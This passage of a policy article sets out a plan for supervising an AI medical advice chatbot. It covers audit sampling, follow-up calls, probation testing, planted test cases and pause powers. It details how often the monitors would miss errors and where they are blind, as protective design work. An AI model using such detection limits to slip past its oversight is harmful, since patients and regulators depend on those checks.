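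Managers could hide such a backlog by giving clinicians four minutes per case, or by letting the AI's advice go out unless somebody objects. The Utah memo notes that covering clinicians already often approve ordinary prescription refills from a queue with little individual review. Nonalgorithmic reports that under draft legislation Utah published in November 2026, neither review by an overloaded clinician nor approval by default would count as meaningful.

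The plan instead limits waiting times, and these limits are also assumptions. When the oldest case has waited 15 minutes, the service calls in reserve clinicians. At 30 minutes, it stops accepting new non-urgent consultations and gives waiting patients the more cautious advice. That fallback is safe for an hour but not for a day, because without any reviewers the service could send up to 710 people to hospital unnecessarily.

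### Finding the emergencies that nobody escalated

Auditors also read a random sample of 100 of the 9,200 remaining conversations each day, which takes ten hours. With 10 missed emergencies among the 9,200, the sample would contain 0.11 on average (100 × 10/9,200). Even if the auditors recognised every missed emergency they read, they would find about one every nine days.

Sampling more heavily among risky complaints finds far more. Assume that 1,000 of the 9,200 conversations are about problems such as chest pain, breathlessness or fever in a baby, and that these include eight of the ten missed emergencies. If auditors read 80 of the risky conversations and 20 of the others, the expected number found is

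80 × 8/1,000 + 20 × 2/8,200 = 0.64 a day,

or about two every three days. This is six times the yield of the random sample for the same ten hours of work. If the ministry has guessed wrong and the risky group contains only one of the ten, auditors will find 0.10 a day, almost as many as with random sampling.

Basil and colleagues report a similar approach in the Malian Red Cross programme, where two districts concentrated some later rounds of supervision on the CHWs who had performed worst. In this plan, auditors target types of complaint instead of workers.

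The error rate from a weighted sample needs to be corrected before anyone quotes it. Each error found in the risky group represents 12.5 errors in the whole service (1,000/80), and each error found among the others represents 410 (8,200/20). Without these weights, the software would look six times as dangerous as it is.

The 20 ordinary conversations are meant to catch dangers nobody predicted, but they do so slowly. Even if auditors find no errors in a month's 600 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.5% by the rule of three, or 41 missed emergencies a day. Reports from outside the service can reveal some of the errors this sample misses. According to TechRepublic, Legion's last stage includes audits prompted by incidents. In this plan, a complaint or an unexpected hospital admission would lead auditors to read every recent conversation about the same problem.

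Transcripts also omit whatever patients don't mention. If only four in ten missed emergencies are visible in the transcripts, the weighted audit finds 0.26 a day, or about one every four days.

Callers therefore telephone the same 100 patients three days later, which is when a CHW would see a child with pneumonia again. They ask open questions about what happened and whether the patient received care. If half the patients answer, reviewing transcripts and making calls will together find 70% of the missed emergencies in the sample (40% plus half of the remaining 60%), or nearly one every two days. If each patient takes six minutes, including failed attempts, the calls take ten hours a day. Patients in hospital may be the least likely to answer, so callers should also try a relative.

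Medical records could reveal a pregnancy or new kidney disease that the patient did not mention. The Utah memo recommends encouraging patients to connect their records but not requiring it, partly because about 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Those adults may have little in their records.

### How long probation should last

New software starts on probation, with clinicians checking its advice before patients receive it, as in the first stage of Utah's pilots. The ministry wants 95% confidence that serious errors (missed emergencies) occur in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases the software would answer alone. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 reviewed cases without a serious error, or 300 hours of review. The service could collect that many cases in a morning, so the length of probation depends on how quickly clinicians can review them. During probation,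 the service should admit only as many patients as the reviewers can handle.

A standard of one missed emergency per 1,000 cases is less strict than it sounds, because software that just met it would still miss about nine a day among 9,200 cases. The imagined service, which misses one in 920, would pass only 4% of the time.

Good software can fail too. Allowing one error in a longer test makes that less likely.

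| True rate of serious errors | Passes 3,000 cases with none | Passes 4,750 cases with at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 90% | 99% |

The ministry must choose between the tests in advance. If it starts with 3,000 cases and extends the test only if it finds an error, software with an error rate of one in 1,000 will pass 7.6% of the time rather than 5%.

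The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* expects companies to publish how often reviewers disagree with the AI and, for comparison, a measured rate of disagreement between humans. To measure the human rate, two clinicians in this plan independently read 300 of the probation cases, which adds 30 hours.

### Which updates restart the count

This plan, unlike Doctronic's agreement with Utah, restarts the count whenever a change could make the software's advice less cautious or alter the questions it asks.

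| Change | Effect on probation |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Restarts for all complaints |
| New general instructions to the model | Restarts for all complaints |
| A hard stop removed or narrowed | Restarts for the affected complaints |
| New guideline for one illness | Restarts for that illness |
| New language | Starts separately for patients who use it |
| A hard stop added | Continues, but managers watch the queue |
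| New layout or colours | Continues if the full set of written tests gives the same results |

A company might object that this discourages improvements. One full restart a month would take 3,600 hours a year, or about ten a day, which is manageable next to 80 hours of escalation review. Weekly restarts would take 43 hours a day, so companies would have to group small changes. A company can release an urgent safety fix immediately and begin its probation afterwards, since patients should not keep getting advice the company knows is dangerous.

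The old version can keep serving most patients during probation while the new one runs silently on the same conversations, as AI Consult did for some of Penda's clinicians. If the two versions differ in an assumed 3% of 10,000 conversations, clinicians can read all 300 differences in 30 hours. But the new version might have asked different questions and got different answers if it had been talking to the patients, and clinicians who read only the differences will miss errors that both versions make. The comparison can help a company reject a bad update early, but the new version still needs probation even if the result is good.

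### Planted cases for the software and its reviewers

The plan tests the software with two kinds of planted cases. Every night and before every update, the software answers 300 written emergencies. Scripted patients also use the live service, and some mention the important symptom only if asked, as in the Benin study. Utah requires applicants with generative AI to submit their own test cases, and the state may try to make the product fail. In this plan, the auditor writes the scripts and keeps them secret from the company.

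Reviewers get planted cases too. Assume that 16 a day enter the review queue, that reviewing them takes 1.6 hours in total, and that the AI's draft advice is dangerously mild in eight of them. Reviewers know that there are planted cases but not which ones they are. Clinicians should agree to being tested this way when they take the job. No planted case may reach a real ambulance service or hospital.

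After 30 days, reviewers will have seen 240 planted errors. If they catch 70%, the margin of error is about six percentage points, which is precise enough to judge the review system as a whole but not to rank individuals. With 20 clinicians, each would see about 12 planted errors a month, and one who truly catches 70% would catch seven or fewer more than a quarter of the time. Supervisors could use the missed cases for coaching long before they had enough data to justify a dismissal.

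Probation also has to be longer because reviewers miss some errors. If they notice 70% of serious errors, 3,000 clean cases show only that the true rate of serious errors is below about one in 700, and showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 4,300 cases. If they noticed only 15.8%, as junior clinicians did with false statements from GPT-4o, it would take 19,000. These numbers cover only errors visible in a transcript, so callers should give priority to patients who used the new version.

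Planted cases can reveal automation bias before it harms patients. If reviewers wrongly lowered the urgency of 5% of the 90 emergencies the software escalated, they would miss four or five emergencies a day, on top of the ten the software misses. An audit of only the unescalated conversations would not find the reviewers' errors.

### Who may stop the service

Pausing the whole service would return every case to prior review, which would take 1,000 clinician-hours a day. Most patients would get no advice, and some would guess what to do. A pause should therefore cover as few types of complaint as possible. Assuming chest pain accounts for 300 conversations a day, clinicians could take over all of them in 30 clinician-hours a day while the company looks for the fault.

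| Who may pause | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The software, automatically | It fails a planted danger-sign case | Clinicians review all advice on that complaint first |
| Any clinician on duty | She sees a dangerous error that is likely to recur | The same, without a manager's permission |
| The independent auditor | Eight missed emergencies found in a week | Clinicians review all risky complaints first, and the service closes to other new patients if staff run short |
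| The regulator | A death the advice may have caused, or a company that withholds data | The affected part closes, or the whole service if the cause is unknown |

The auditor's trigger is eight or more missed emergencies in a week. Transcripts and calls should reveal about 3.2 a week, so chance alone would set off the trigger about once in 64 weeks. If an update doubled the number of missed emergencies, reaching the trigger would take more than three weeks on average, and about 230 additional emergencies would go unrecognised in the meantime. Written tests before release therefore protect better against a bad update than any audit of this size.

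This plan follows Utah's newer pilots in returning to prior review after serious harm. Doctronic's older agreement simply lets the state or the company end it at any time and for any reason. Under this plan, the company may pause its own service at any time, but only the regulator or whoever ordered a pause may lift it.

Outsiders may hesitate to accept the power to pause the service. For systems that act before a clinician reviews the advice, Utah's draft legislation would treat anyone with the practical ability to disable the system as a health care provider whom patients can sue for malpractice. Nonalgorithmic raises the question of whether that could include a hospital that configures the system. The same wording might also cover an auditor with a stop button. If a legislature wants independent people to use such a button, it should protect those who pause a service in good faith.

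To fund the audit, the company pays the regulator a fee on every consultation. The regulator appoints the auditor for a fixed term and pays it the same amount whatever it finds. Assuming clinicians cost $100 an hour and callers $40, reading the transcripts and making the follow-up calls costs $1,400 a day, or 14 cents per consultation. The auditor can read transcripts with identities removed, as at Nolla, but follow-up calls require telephone numbers. A separate team holds these and makes the calls, and the auditor sends it only a case number and a list of questions.

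### Staffing compared with a CHW programme

| Work | Hours a day |
|---|---|
| Review of escalated cases | 80 |
| Full consultations for one in 15 of them | 9 |
| Audit of 100 transcripts | 10 |
| Follow-up calls | 10 |
| Planted cases in the queue | 2 |
| Monthly probation (4,300 cases, 300 read twice) | 15 |
| Total | 126 |

This takes 21 people on duty each day, or about 29 full-time staff, not counting managers, engineers and reserve clinicians. That averages 45 seconds of human checking per consultation.

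The Malian programme used much more supervision time. Basil and colleagues count 2,705 supervision visits in three years, by teams of at least three people. If each visit took three people half a day, including travel, supervisors spent nearly ten minutes per sick-child consultation, about 13 times as much as in this plan. They aimed to look at six cases per visit, roughly 8% of all consultations. Clinicians in this plan read a similar share, but nearly all the Malian supervisors' checks came after the child had gone home.

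At the Malian rate, a programme would need about 24,000 CHWs to handle 10,000 consultations a day, and about 1,200 full-time supervisors at one for every 20 CHWs. But CHWs examine children and give them medicine, while the chatbot's 29 staff mostly read and make phone calls. The clinics that receive the chatbot's patients also need their own staff.

Several of the plan's parts have been tried only separately or in other settings. CHW programmes have used danger signs for decades, but with workers who can look at the child. AMIE's reviewers handled written cases with actors, so reviewers facing a busy queue of real emergencies could be much slower and less accurate than assumed. Experiments with planted errors have lasted an hour or so, which is too short to show whether reviewers would stay alert for months. Utah's pilots have not reported moving beyond prior review, so they offer no results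 yet on sampling, renewed probation or pausing a service that patients have come to rely on.

None of the cases tests the sampling weights or the auditor's trigger either. The ministry could first check the assumptions that matter most by running the follow-up calls on a random sample for a month before it sets the other numbers. If the calls showed 30 missed emergencies a day instead of ten, the ministry would need to broaden the hard stops before improving the audit.
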